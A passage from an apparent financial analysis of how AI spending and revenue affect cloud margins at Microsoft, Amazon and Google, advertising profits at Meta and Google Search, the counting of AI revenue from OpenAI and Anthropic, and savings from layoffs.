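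Google Cloud's margin is less comparable with AWS's than it appears, because Alphabet leaves the cost of some shared AI research out of its divisions' results. Google Services and Google Cloud together earned about $50.3 billion in the third quarter, but Alphabet earned $40.6 billion. The $9.7 billion difference covers shared research, ventures such as Waymo and head-office costs. If a quarter of that were charged to Google Cloud, its margin would be 28%, still well above its 2025 level.

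### Microsoft's falling cloud gross margin

Microsoft reports a gross margin for Microsoft Cloud, which includes Azure, the online versions of Office and parts of LinkedIn. This table shows this margin alongside Azure's growth.

| Period | Azure revenue growth | Microsoft Cloud gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 30% | 71% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 34% | 69% |
| July–September 2025 | 40% | 68% |
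| April–June 2026 | 43% | 65% |
| July–September 2026 | 48% | 66% |
| October–December 2026 (forecast) | 49–50% | about 65% |

Microsoft has changed its explanation for falling margins. In its *Earnings Release FY26 Q1* of October 2025, it attributed a slight fall in company-wide gross margin to the expansion of its AI infrastructure. A year later, in Microsoft's *Q1 FY2027 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), finance chief Amy Hood attributed the fall in the cloud margin to a "sales mix shift to Azure" and said the margins of individual products had improved.

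An average margin can fall even if no product becomes less profitable, because lower-margin products can grow as a share of revenue. Azure brought in $33.2 billion in July to September 2026, about 52% of Microsoft Cloud revenue, up from roughly 46% a year earlier. If Azure had a gross margin of 50% and the other products 82% in both periods, the average would fall from 67.4% to 65.4%, about as much as the reported decline. Hood's explanation is plausible if Azure's gross margin is about 30 points lower than that of the other products.

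The mix shift does not rule out AI as a cause, since AI is one of the main reasons Azure is growing so fast. In July, Microsoft still cited investment in AI infrastructure and heavier use of its products alongside the mix shift.

Heavier use lowers the margin when customers pay a fixed price. If a customer pays $30 a month for an AI assistant that costs $6 to run, the gross margin is 80%. If the customer uses it twice as much, the cost rises to $12 and the margin falls to 60%. Microsoft had this problem with GitHub Copilot, its assistant for programmers. The company began charging for it by usage in June 2026, and margins in the segment that includes Copilot improved that quarter.

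Microsoft Cloud's gross profit has grown even though its gross margin percentage has fallen. Gross profit was about $42 billion in July to September 2026, up roughly a quarter from about $33 billion a year earlier.

### Why the margins moved in different directions

Part of the contrast comes from comparing different measures. The figures for AWS and Google Cloud are operating margins, which can rise even as the direct cost of computing grows, if research, sales and administration shrink as a share of revenue. Microsoft's closest equivalent was Intelligent Cloud, the segment built around Azure, which also sells server software. Its gross margin had fallen, but its operating margin in April to June 2026 was 41%, about the same as a year earlier and higher than AWS's in the following quarter. Google Cloud, which used to make a loss, has been catching up.

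The companies also started from different positions. Google Cloud paid for sales staff, engineers and a worldwide network before it had enough customers to cover the cost, and growth spreads that cost over more revenue. Microsoft Cloud began with highly profitable office software, so its average margin falls as computing becomes a larger part of the business. AWS has no office software business of that size.

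A shortage of computing capacity helps all three companies. Jassy said in July that Amazon would not have enough capacity to meet demand in 2026 or, probably, in 2027 (Millward, *Amazon Q2 Earnings*, 2026). In October he said that customers were taking AI chips almost as fast as AWS could install them (D'Innocenzio, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, 2026). AWS's accelerating growth supports these claims, though executives spending this much have an incentive to describe demand this way.

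A shortage of computing capacity helped Microsoft profit from efficiency gains. Its engineers found ways to serve more customers with the same machines, and Microsoft sold the extra capacity almost at once, at little additional cost. Customers also paid more per token than Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, had expected. If supply catches up with demand, the same efficiency gains would leave machines idle or push prices down, and would raise the margin much less.

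Custom chips probably help Amazon and Google more than Microsoft. A cloud company that designs its own chips avoids paying part of Nvidia's large profit margin, though it has to fund the design work. On its *Q3 earnings call* in 2025, Google credited its rising cloud margin to products built with its own technology. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call*, it repeated that owning every layer, from chips to models, set its cloud apart. Microsoft's Maia chips arrived later, and most of the new AI chips in its biggest regions still come from Nvidia.

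The size of this advantage is hard to establish. Jassy said that customers using Amazon's custom chips, including its ordinary Graviton processors, saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter, as 鲍 reports. Amazon's own saving could be larger or smaller. Microsoft also rents some AI capacity from other firms, so part of what its customers pay becomes those firms' profit.

Because depreciation lags capital spending, current margins overstate the profitability of all three cloud businesses. At AWS, depreciation and amortisation had already reached 19% of sales in early 2026. If that share rose to 25% and nothing else changed, AWS's margin would fall from 38.7% to about 33%, below its 2024 level.

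### What the companies count as AI revenue

Instead of a separate line for AI revenue, the three cloud companies give investors a variety of other measures:

| Company | Measure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Annual run rate of its AI business | Above $37 billion in January–March 2026, up 123% |
| | Paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, its office assistant | Over 30 million in July 2026 |
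| | Foundry revenue | More than tripled in the year to July–September 2026 |
| Amazon | Spending on Bedrock by Fortune 500 companies | Nearly seven times that of a year earlier |
| | Tokens that Bedrock processed | Nearly 17 times as many as a year earlier |
| Alphabet | Share of existing cloud customers using its AI products | Over 70% in the third quarter of 2025 |

Only the first is an amount of money for AI as a whole, and Microsoft did not define it when announcing it in April. For a fast-growing product, a run rate also depends heavily on the period chosen. If revenue is $1 billion, $2 billion and $3 billion in three successive months, the run rate is $24 billion based on the quarter and $36 billion based on the last month.

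It is also unclear which sales to count as AI revenue. OpenAI rents ordinary processors and storage from Microsoft along with AI chips, and Microsoft could count all of that or only the chips. Bundles raise the same problem. Microsoft's new E7 subscription combines Copilot with office software, security and tools for managing agents, so Microsoft has to decide how much of the price to attribute to AI.

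Copilot subscriptions allow a rough check. Microsoft launched the business version in 2023 at $30 a month per seat, and at that price 30 million seats would bring in $10.8 billion a year. The real figure is probably lower, because large customers negotiate discounts. *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nadella declined to update the number of seats in October, although he said that use had grown by half in a quarter. Companies can choose which measures to publish each quarter, and they have an incentive to choose the ones that look best.

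Amazon's multiples are hard to convert into dollars because a sevenfold rise in spending by one group of customers does not show Bedrock's total growth or profit. 鲍 notes that Bedrock brings in billions of dollars a year, and Millward (2026) reports in *Amazon Q3 Earnings* that Jassy thinks it could become as large as EC2, AWS's main computing service.

### How much comes from OpenAI and Anthropic

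OpenAI is Microsoft's largest disclosed AI customer. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including payments under an agreement that gives it a share of OpenAI's revenue, according to *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026). At the end of that year, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6.0 billion of such revenue, about three months' worth at the average rate. Microsoft does not disclose its profit on these sales, but the revenue share should be very profitable because Microsoft provides no extra computing in return.

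*Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI contributed $10 billion to Microsoft's revenue in July to September 2026. That was 11% of the total and more than Xbox or search advertising brought in. It equals about 30% of Azure revenue, though some of it may fall outside Azure. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) cites an outside analysis that puts OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue at around 70%. The filings make this estimate plausible, because the $24.1 billion from OpenAI is 65% of Microsoft's $37 billion AI run rate. The comparison is imperfect because the $24.1 billion covers a full year, while the run rate scales up a shorter period.

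Microsoft prefers a wider comparison, and said in July that nearly 90% of its cloud revenue in fiscal 2026 came from customers other than the developers of the most advanced AI models. This is compatible with Corden's figure, because most of Microsoft's cloud revenue has little to do with AI. But the concentration has grown since then. OpenAI's $10 billion in the latest quarter equaled about 16% of Microsoft Cloud revenue.

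The backlog is more concentrated than current sales. Microsoft had commercial contracts worth $677 billion at the end of September 2026, up 73% from a year earlier, and expected about 30% of that to become revenue within twelve months. At the end of June, the backlog was up 84% from a year earlier, or 25% excluding OpenAI. Those growth rates imply that OpenAI accounted for at least $218 billion of the $678 billion June backlog, or about a third. In January, Microsoft had put OpenAI's share at about 45%.

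AWS's backlog was $578 billion at the end of September, according to 鲍. Google Cloud's was more than $460 billion at the end of March, nearly twice the total three months earlier. Anthropic is a major customer of both. Its filing for a public share offering commits it to spend at least $276.2 billion with the three cloud companies, whether or not it uses the capacity (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). The next table compares these commitments with the size of each cloud business. The dates and investment terms come from *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

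| | Google | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum spending by Anthropic | $121.3bn | $110.0bn | $44.9bn |
| Agreement runs until | July 2033 | April 2036 | May 2033 |
| Average per year | about $17bn | about $11bn | about $6.5bn |
| Average as a share of current yearly cloud revenue | 14% | 6% | 5% (of Azure) |
| Minimum as a share of latest known backlog | 26% | 19% | 7% |
| Shares bought in Anthropic in spring 2026 | $10.0bn | $5.0bn | – |
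| Further financing available | up to $20bn | up to $15bn | – |

These shares are approximate, because Anthropic's payments will vary from year to year and some of the contracts may be newer than the backlog figures. Google could also depend on Anthropic more than the table shows. An earlier report put Anthropic's commitment to Google Cloud at $200 billion over five years, and Zinner could not establish whether that figure covered the same agreements. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further computing on Google's TPUs between 2028 and 2031, though Google is only one of the suppliers.

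OpenAI also buys from AWS, and Amazon announced a new agreement with OpenAI in October. Amazon's list of new AWS contracts includes both OpenAI and Meta. Meta's payments will raise Amazon's revenue and Meta's costs.

Nadella played down the value of such customers on Microsoft's October call. Selling a lot of capacity to four customers can produce a few quarters of growth, he said, but "that's not a business as far as I'm concerned". Microsoft is now trying to sell to a wider range of companies. All the growth in its backlog between March and June came from customers other than the leading model developers. But in the next quarter, one large Azure contract helped limit a decline in the backlog.

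### Is the revenue circular?

Critics describe some of this revenue as circular because the cloud companies invest in AI developers that then spend money on their clouds. Suppose a cloud company buys $10 billion of new shares in a developer, and the developer spends all of that money on the company's cloud. Providing the computing costs the cloud company $6 billion in cash. It reports $10 billion of revenue and $4 billion of operating income, but it has $6 billion less cash than before and now holds shares in its customer.

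Buying the shares doesn't reduce operating income or free cash flow, because companies record the purchase as an investment. If the shares later become worthless, the company records the $10 billion loss in non-operating income. The $4 billion of operating income stays in the accounts, even though the company lost money on the whole arrangement. Circular revenue therefore distorts operating income more than any other measure, although operating income is otherwise the best guide to how the businesses are doing.

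Amazon's further financing of Anthropic is linked to Anthropic's purchases from Amazon. According to Zinner, the money becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets targets for computing capacity under their commercial contracts. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older interest-free loans to Anthropic, which it can choose to recover by paying Anthropic less for its products. Google has gone further with Crux AI. It holds a stake in the company, has promised guarantees and counts the company's contract in its backlog.

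But the cloud companies invest much less than they are due to receive. If Google and Amazon provided all the financing in the table, their investment would total $50 billion, or 22% of the $231 billion that Anthropic must spend with them. The gap is even clearer at Microsoft, which has committed about $13 billion to OpenAI since 2019. OpenAI brought Microsoft almost twice that amount in fiscal 2026 alone. Most of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers or from other investors.

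How long the revenue lasts depends partly on whether AI developers pay their cloud bills with money from other investors or from sales to their own customers. Money from other investors isn't circular in the narrow sense, but they can stop providing it if they lose confidence. Sales to customers are a firmer basis, and Anthropic's accounts suggest that its sales now cover its computing bill. In the first half of 2025, the company spent about twice its revenue on computing and infrastructure. A year later, it spent 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, or about $9 billion, on the same things.

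This is good evidence against the claim that the cloud companies are mainly buying their own services through Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from the cloud companies, which use its models in their products, and some probably comes from start-ups that depend on investors' money. But Anthropic's sales to other customers would still cover its computing bill unless these two groups made up almost half of its sales.

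The larger risk is that Anthropic's compute obligations last until the 2030s, while its customers can leave at any time (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). Anthropic can cancel the three cloud agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach, although it can also cancel some Microsoft capacity if it is never delivered. The cloud companies therefore have a right to be paid, but they can collect only what Anthropic is able to pay.

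Anthropic could first cut its spending on computing from SpaceX's AI business. It has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion there, but either side can end the contracts on 90 days' notice after early 2027. Anthropic is also counting on growth to cover the bill. At full capacity, which it expects in December 2026, it would pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month, more than its average monthly revenue of $2.7 billion in the first half of the year.

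## Has AI raised profits from advertising?

In the third quarter of 2026, advertising revenue grew 26% at Meta and 12% in Google Search. Operating income grew more slowly, by about 11% at Meta and at most 9% at Google Services, excluding fines and Meta's legal settlement. AI probably helped Meta show more ads and charge more for them, although much of this effect came from ranking models, an older kind of AI than generative AI. Searches have increased alongside Google's AI answers, but Google earns less from ads in its conversational AI search than in ordinary search.

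### How better matching raises revenue

Meta auctions the space for each ad. Most advertisers want conversions, such as purchases or app installations, and they bid more when a conversion is more likely. Suppose a shoe seller will pay $20 per sale and one in every 1,000 people who see its ad buys a pair. Showing the ad once is then worth 2 cents to the seller. If Meta finds a better-suited audience and the share who buy rises by 10%, each showing is worth 2.2 cents. Competition between advertisers determines how much of the extra 0.2 cents goes to Meta.

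AI can also increase the number of ads Meta shows. When AI recommends posts and videos that people like, they stay longer and see more ads. The number also rises when Meta gains users, puts more ads between posts or brings ads to apps that had none.

Advertising revenue is the number of ads shown multiplied by the average price per ad. In the third quarter of 2026, Meta's number of ads rose 10% and its average price rose 14%, which implies revenue growth of about 25% (1.10 × 1.14 = 1.254). EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reports an increase of 26%, to $63.1 billion, and rounding explains the difference. The next table gives year-over-year growth for several quarters, using Meta's reports, Hornstein's *Online Commerce Ads Boost Meta; Threads Users Rise*, and AdExchanger's *Meta crushed Q2 ad revenue*.

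| Quarter | Ads shown | Average price per ad | Advertising revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | +10% | +10% | +22% |
| April–June 2025 | +11% | +9% | about +21% |
| July–September 2025 | +14% | +10% | +26% |
| October–December 2025 | +18% | +6% | +24% |
| April–June 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27% |
| July–September 2026 | +10% | +14% | +26% |

Showing more ads usually lowers the average price, partly because many of the extra ads appear in countries and apps where advertisers pay less. Volume and price can still rise together if ads work better or if advertisers have more to spend. Morningstar's *Meta earnings* credits AI with raising both in the second quarter of 2026, though both were already growing by 10% in 2024 and AI was not the only cause in 2026. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li attributed the higher price partly to exchange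 rates and a better economy than a year earlier. Meta also had 3% more daily users and had finished introducing ads on Threads, its text-based social network.

### The gains that Meta reports

Meta tells investors how much individual AI systems have improved its ads. The table lists the main claims since early 2025. The figures for the second quarter of 2025 come from Investmentwiki's *Meta Platforms:Quarterly Results/2025 Q2*, and the rest come from Meta's earnings calls, including the *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) and the *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026).

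| Quarter | System | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Second, 2025 | Andromeda, which selects several thousand candidates from tens of millions of ads | About 4% more conversions on Facebook |
| | GEM, a large model for ranking ads | About 5% more conversions on Instagram, 3% on Facebook |
| | Lattice, a shared design that replaces many specialised models | About 4% more conversions on Facebook |
| Third, 2025 | Lattice, extended to ads for apps | Nearly 3% more conversions from those ads |
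| | A new model that ranks ads as people use the app | Over 2% more conversions on Instagram, in testing |
| Fourth, 2025 | GEM and a model that learns from longer histories of behaviour | 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook, over 1% more conversions on Instagram |
| | Another new model that ranks ads as people use the app | 3% higher conversion rates on Instagram |
| Second, 2026 | GEM and models of users' interests | 8.3% more ad clicks and 15.7% more conversions on Facebook |
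| | Language models that infer users' preferences | 1% more app conversions on Instagram, in early pilots |

Meta also credits better recommendations with a 5% increase in time spent on Facebook and a 10% increase on Threads in the third quarter of 2025, followed by another 20% on Threads in the fourth. Gains on its mature apps can be much smaller. Its largest single improvement ever to the ranking of Reels, its short videos, increased the number of Instagram sessions by 0.15%.

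These gains cannot simply be added together. Combined, the three Facebook gains in the second quarter of 2025 would raise conversions by 11%, and four such quarters would raise them by 54%, but Meta's average ad price rose only 9% to 12% in most of the quarters above. Some of the gains probably overlap or apply to only part of Facebook, and advertisers may keep some of the benefit by paying less per conversion.

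Meta said little about how it measured most of the gains. Companies usually test a new system on a random group of users and compare them with users who still have the old one. This works well for clicks, but it can exaggerate the effect on revenue when advertisers have fixed budgets. Suppose an advertiser has $1,000 to spend, and the new system draws $550 of it to one group, leaving $450 for an equal-sized group on the old system. The test would show 22% more revenue from the new system, even though Meta's total revenue had not changed.

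Ordinary conversion counts are also an imperfect measure of what ads are worth to advertisers, because some conversions may have happened without the ad. A model that is good at finding likely buyers can raise the count by showing ads to people who were about to buy anyway. Meta offers advertisers a feature that aims instead for sales that would not have happened without the ad, and reported that its latest version produced 24% more of these sales than the standard method.

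In October 2026, Meta said that advertisers who followed recommendations from its AI business assistant had nearly 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion and spent 9% more than similar businesses that did not, according to EconoTimes. Businesses that choose to follow such advice may already be growing faster. The two figures are also inconsistent if they cover the same advertisers and period, because 5% more conversions at the same cost per conversion would require only 5% more spending.

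To check these claims, outsiders would need the test designs and the effect on total revenue. Meta has not said how much of its revenue growth came from AI. The claims are still some evidence that AI had an effect, since ad prices kept rising while Meta showed many more ads.

### How much of the gain comes from generative AI?

Companies used machine learning to run advertising auctions long before ChatGPT. Most of the systems in the table are ranking models, which predict how likely a person is to click on an ad or buy something. Large language models (LLMs), the type of system behind ChatGPT, produce text.

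Meta brought LLMs into its ad business late. In October 2025, it still described using them to understand posts and videos as a major project for 2026, although Threads already used them for recommendations. By July 2026, Meta was using an LLM to analyse every public Reel and Feed post on Instagram, and had put its first generative model into the system that selects candidate ads. The only advertising gain Meta had attributed specifically to LLMs by then was the 1% from early pilots. LLMs therefore explain little of Meta's advertising growth in 2025 and an unknown part of its growth in 2026.

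The two kinds of AI share technology, however. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the systems behind Facebook, Instagram and ads as "three giant transformers", the design that LLMs also use. Ranking models use GPUs too, and Meta doubled the number it used to train GEM in the last quarter of 2025. Some of the infrastructure spending that people associate with chatbots has therefore improved ordinary ad ranking.

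Meta also sells generative AI to advertisers as a way to make ads. More than 9 million small businesses used at least one of its creative tools in mid-2026, and revenue connected with its video generation tools had reached an annual rate of $10 billion by the end of 2025. Many of the advertisers would have bought ads anyway, so the $10 billion is not all new revenue.

The same caution applies to Advantage+, Meta's set of tools for automating whole campaigns. Its annualized revenue rose from $60 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to more than $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but its share of Meta's advertising revenue rose only slightly, from 30% to about 32%.

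Comparing Meta's recent growth with its growth in mid-2024 gives a rough estimate of the newer AI's effect. If advertising revenue had grown at the mid-2024 rate of 22% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, it would have been about $61 billion that quarter, $2 billion less than it was. The newer AI may have added more than that, because growth might have slowed without new technology, or less, because some of the acceleration came from the economy and exchange rates.

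### Clicks and prices in Google Search

AI could reduce Google's advertising revenue in two ways. People may ask a rival chatbot instead of searching, or they may read an answer written by Google's own AI and not click on an ad. Google shows such answers above its usual results in AI Overviews and also offers a conversational form of search called AI Mode.

Google's paid clicks rose 8% in the third quarter of 2026 and the average cost per click rose 4%, according to figures in Rijo. Together these account for the 12% growth in Search revenue, to $63.4 billion. Paid clicks rose 11% over the first nine months, which implies growth of around 12% to 13% in the first half. Cost per click also rose 4% over the nine months, so the slowdown came from clicks, as one would expect if AI answers were starting to replace them. The measure also includes clicks in Gmail, Google Maps and Google Play, so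 it does not show exactly what happened on the search page.

Search revenue had grown 19% in the first quarter and 17% in the second. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google gave low ad income from AI Mode as one reason for the latest slowdown. Exchange rates account for another part of the fall in growth since the first quarter, when they added about three percentage points to Alphabet's total revenue growth. YouTube's advertising growth also slowed, which AI Mode does not explain. It fell from 13% in the second quarter to 9% in the third, according to *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (Cobb, 2026).

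Google argues that AI answers expand the market by encouraging people to search more. In Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025), Pichai credited AI Overviews and AI Mode with faster growth in searches, and Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, said that the growth included searches with commercial intent. A year later, searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years, but Pichai did not give the rate (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Alphabet shares fall 12.6% as AI Mode monetization trails traditional search*). If searches grew by 15%, for example, revenue per search fell by almost 3% and paid clicks per search by 6%. A fall in revenue per search would not be a loss if the additional searches would not have happened without AI.

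An analyst on Alphabet's April 2026 call said that ads had historically appeared on about 20% of searches. An AI answer to a question about history or grammar therefore costs Google little advertising revenue, but one that recommends a washing machine could replace a valuable ad click. Schindler thought the 20% could rise, because Google's Gemini models can match ads to long and complex searches that used to be hard to earn money from. AI Mode searches are about three times as long as traditional ones.

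Google also has evidence that AI helps advertisers, though it is weaker than Meta's. Schindler said that Gemini was making ads nearly 10% more relevant in products such as Google Maps and Discover, Google's feed of recommended articles. More than 30% of customers' spending on search ads went through campaigns that use Google's newer AI tools, AI Max and Performance Max. Like the Advantage+ figure, the 30% figure measures how widely advertisers use the tools, not how much revenue the tools add.

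The gap between AI Mode and traditional search may narrow as Google puts more ads in AI Mode. It is expanding them to more countries and introducing ads in the US that can appear during longer conversations. The separate Gemini app still had no ads in April 2026. It had reached 1 billion users by October, according to Xinhua. Google could earn a lot from these users later, but for now it makes money from their questions only through subscriptions.

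Alphabet's shares fell 12.6% the day after its third-quarter results. The fall does not measure the threat from AI answers, because investors learned several things at once. TechSpot's *Alphabet shares plunge over 10%* (2026) also reports that earnings per share were $2.12, below the expected $3.01, and that free cash flow had turned negative.

### What AI answers cost

The following table shows how the extra computing needed for AI answers can affect a search engine that earns $30 in ad revenue per 1,000 searches. All the figures are invented and assume that AI answers triple the computing cost per search but lead people to search 10% more.

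| | Searches | Ad revenue | Computing cost | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links only | 1,000 | $30.00 | $2.00 | $28.00 |
| AI answers | 1,100 | $33.00 | $6.60 | $26.40 |
| AI answers at 30% lower cost | 1,100 | $33.00 | $4.62 | $28.38 |
| The same, with 5% less revenue per search | 1,100 | $31.35 | $4.62 | $26.73 |

AI answers raise revenue in all three cases but raise profit in only one. Small changes in cost or ad income can decide whether AI answers pay for themselves. Google has said it reduced the cost of its core AI answers by more than 30% after moving AI Overviews and AI Mode to its Gemini 3 models. It did not disclose the cost itself, so outsiders cannot tell how close its search business is to any of these cases.

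The results of Google Services are a broader test. The division had operating income of about $39.2 billion on revenue of $96.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a margin of 40.7%. Its margin a year earlier was 42.5%, excluding the $3.5 billion European fine. On that basis, operating income rose about 6% while revenue rose 11%. Alphabet also recorded a $1.0 billion charge for two other European fines. If the whole charge fell in this division and quarter, the margin without it was 41.7% and operating income rose about 9%.

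Google's advertising business is therefore still earning more, but its profit margin has fallen slightly. AI answers are a plausible cause, but the same division includes YouTube, phones and subscriptions, which could also explain the fall. Results were better in the first quarter, when operating income at Google Services grew 24% and the margin reached 45.3%. AI Overviews were already widely used by then, so they evidently don't prevent high margins.

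### Meta's costs

Meta has to pay for nearly all its infrastructure with ad revenue, which was $196.2 billion in 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta's ad business hits record $58B as AI drives conversion gains* (2026). By mid-2026, Meta had only begun to consider selling computing power. Zuckerberg said other companies were offering considerably more for it than Meta had paid. If that demand lasts, Meta could recover part of its costs by selling capacity, but it would have less for its own products.

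For now, costs are absorbing most of the additional revenue. Excluding the legal settlement, Meta kept about 18 cents of each dollar of revenue it added between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, well below its average margin.

Better ad ranking could be very profitable for Meta even if the company spends the proceeds on products that earn little so far. Its costs include developing general-purpose models, an AI assistant and Muse, a personal agent that can carry out tasks such as shopping. Meta doesn't separate these from the cost of ranking ads, so its total costs don't show whether AI has made the ads themselves less profitable.

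Muse is an example. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in its first six weeks, and Zuckerberg estimated that a quarter of them used it on a typical day. Meta said it could earn money from subscriptions and fees on purchases but gave no revenue figure. Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg plans to make Muse use computing power ten times as efficiently within a year and hopes for high profits within several years.

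## How much did layoffs and slower hiring add to margins?

The layoffs of late 2022 and 2023 probably account for 9% to 17% of the rise in the four companies' operating income between 2022 and 2024. Slower hiring contributed more. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together employed about as many people in 2025 as in 2022, while their combined revenue grew 48%. There is little evidence that AI did the work of the people laid off in 2025, and the cuts of 2026 are harder to judge.

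### Headcount and revenue per employee

The table uses the year-end headcounts in the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's years end in June.

| Company | Measure | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Employees (thousands) | 157 | 190 | 183 | 183 | 191 |
| | Revenue per employee ($ million) | 1.65 | 1.49 | 1.68 | 1.91 | 2.11 |
| Amazon | Employees (thousands) | 1,608 | 1,541 | 1,525 | 1,556 | 1,576 |
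| | Revenue per employee ($ million) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Meta | Employees (thousands) | 72 | 86 | 67 | 74 | 79 |
| | Revenue per employee ($ million) | 1.64 | 1.35 | 2.00 | 2.22 | 2.55 |
| Microsoft | Employees (thousands) | 181 | 221 | 221 | 228 | 228 |
| | Revenue per employee ($ million) | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

Headcount has since fallen at two of the companies. Meta had 77,986 employees at the end of March 2026, slightly fewer than it had three months earlier (Meta, 2026). Microsoft had about 223,000 at the end of June (Chapman, 2026, *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts*). Microsoft's annualized revenue per employee rose from $1.36 million in the July to September quarter of 2025 to $1.66 million a year later. Nearly all of that increase came from higher revenue, since headcount fell by only 2%.

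Most of Amazon's employees work in warehouses and delivery, so even large cuts to its office staff of roughly 350,000 barely change its total headcount. Revenue per employee is also a poor measure of how hard or how well people work, because a cloud company that rents out more chips earns more revenue with few extra staff but has to pay for the chips.

### Two rounds of cuts

During the pandemic, demand for online services jumped and the companies hired quickly. Microsoft's headcount grew 22% in fiscal 2022. When growth slowed in 2022, Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that he had wrongly expected the surge to last. Meta announced its first 11,000 job cuts three weeks before ChatGPT came out, so generative AI cannot have been the reason.

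Layoffs became much rarer in 2024, then picked up again. The table lists the main cuts and the charges that went with them.

| Company | Date | Jobs | Charges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | November 2022 and March 2023 | 21,000 | $4.6bn in 2022 and $3.5bn in 2023, including offices |
| Amazon | November 2022 to March 2023 | 27,000 | About $1.1bn of severance |
| Alphabet | January 2023 | 12,000 | $2.1bn of severance |
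| Microsoft | January 2023 | 10,000 | $1.2bn, including $0.8bn of severance |
| Microsoft | May and July 2025 | About 15,000 | – |
| Amazon | October 2025 and January 2026 | 30,000 | About $2.5bn of severance |
| Meta | April to June 2026 | – | $1.2bn of severance |
| Microsoft | July 2026 | 4,800 | Severance and write-downs at Xbox |

Zuckerberg called 2023 a "year of efficiency" for Meta, which removed layers of management, cancelled projects and gave up offices. Meta's revenue rose by $18.3 billion that year while its total costs rose by only about $0.5 billion, so almost all the new revenue became operating income. If costs had grown as fast as revenue, they would have been about $13 billion higher.

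Meta's charges also make the recovery look larger. They reduced operating income by $4.6 billion in 2022. Only about $1 billion of that was severance, and most of the rest came from vacated offices and cancelled data-centre work. When such charges end, profit rises even if staff costs fall no further.

Amazon recorded most of the cost of its latest cuts before most of the people left. It booked $1.8 billion of estimated severance in the third quarter of 2025, mainly for jobs it planned to eliminate, and about $0.7 billion more in the fourth. That is roughly $84,000 per job. If each job cost $200,000 to $400,000 a year, the savings covered the severance within three to five months.

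If Meta paid $90,000 to $150,000 per person, its $1.18 billion severance charge in the second quarter of 2026 covered about 8,000 to 13,000 departures.

In 2026, Microsoft tried to reduce its workforce with fewer layoffs. In the spring it planned to offer voluntary retirement to about 8,750 people, 7% of its US employees. Millward (2026) reports in *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer* that thousands of people left through the programme and thousands more in a separate round of layoffs. The programme cost less than Microsoft (2026) had forecast, but severance and write-downs at Xbox offset some of the benefit.

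In October 2026 Microsoft made a wider buyout offer to about 60,000 employees in the United States, Britain, Canada and India. *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) reports that the package matches the company's standard severance. Employees have until December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December. Microsoft expects few to accept, according to *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* (Bramwell, 2026).

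### What the cuts saved

A simple way to estimate the savings from layoffs is to multiply the number of jobs cut by the full yearly cost of an employee, including salary, bonus, shares, benefits and office space. The companies don't publish this cost for the people they laid off, so the next table uses a range of $200,000 to $400,000 per employee. It also assumes that everyone had left by the start of 2024 and that the companies did not refill the jobs. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

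| Company | Jobs cut, late 2022 and 2023 | Yearly saving | Rise in operating income, 2022 to 2024 | Saving as share of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 12,000 | 2.4–4.8 | 37.6 | 6–13% |
| Amazon | 27,000 | 5.4–10.8 | 56.4 | 10–19% |
| Meta | 21,000 | 4.2–8.4 | 40.5 | 10–21% |
| Microsoft | 10,000 | 2.0–4.0 | 26.0 | 8–15% |
| Total | 70,000 | 14–28 | 160.5 | 9–17% |

The assumption about refilling jobs matters most over longer periods. Meta cut 21,000 jobs, but by the end of 2025 it employed only about 7,600 fewer people than at the end of 2022. It had hired again, often for different work, which offset part of the original saving.

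Layoff counts leave out the people the companies never hired. Estimating that effect requires a guess about how headcount would otherwise have grown. Between 2018 and 2021, Alphabet's headcount grew about two-thirds as fast as its revenue. If headcount at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had grown half as fast as revenue after 2022, the three would have employed about 120,000 more people in 2025. At $200,000 to $400,000 per person, they would have spent another $24 billion to $48 billion.

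Slower hiring and layoffs saved the companies an estimated 2.7% to 5.4% of their 2025 revenue. Their combined operating margin rose 7.2 percentage points, from 31.3% in 2022 to 38.5% in 2025, so by this estimate the saving explains about 40% to 75% of the improvement. The true share could be well below this range, because the companies had hired too many people by 2022 and might have kept headcount flat for a few years anyway. The saving would then be a recovery from over-hiring rather than a lasting gain in efficiency.

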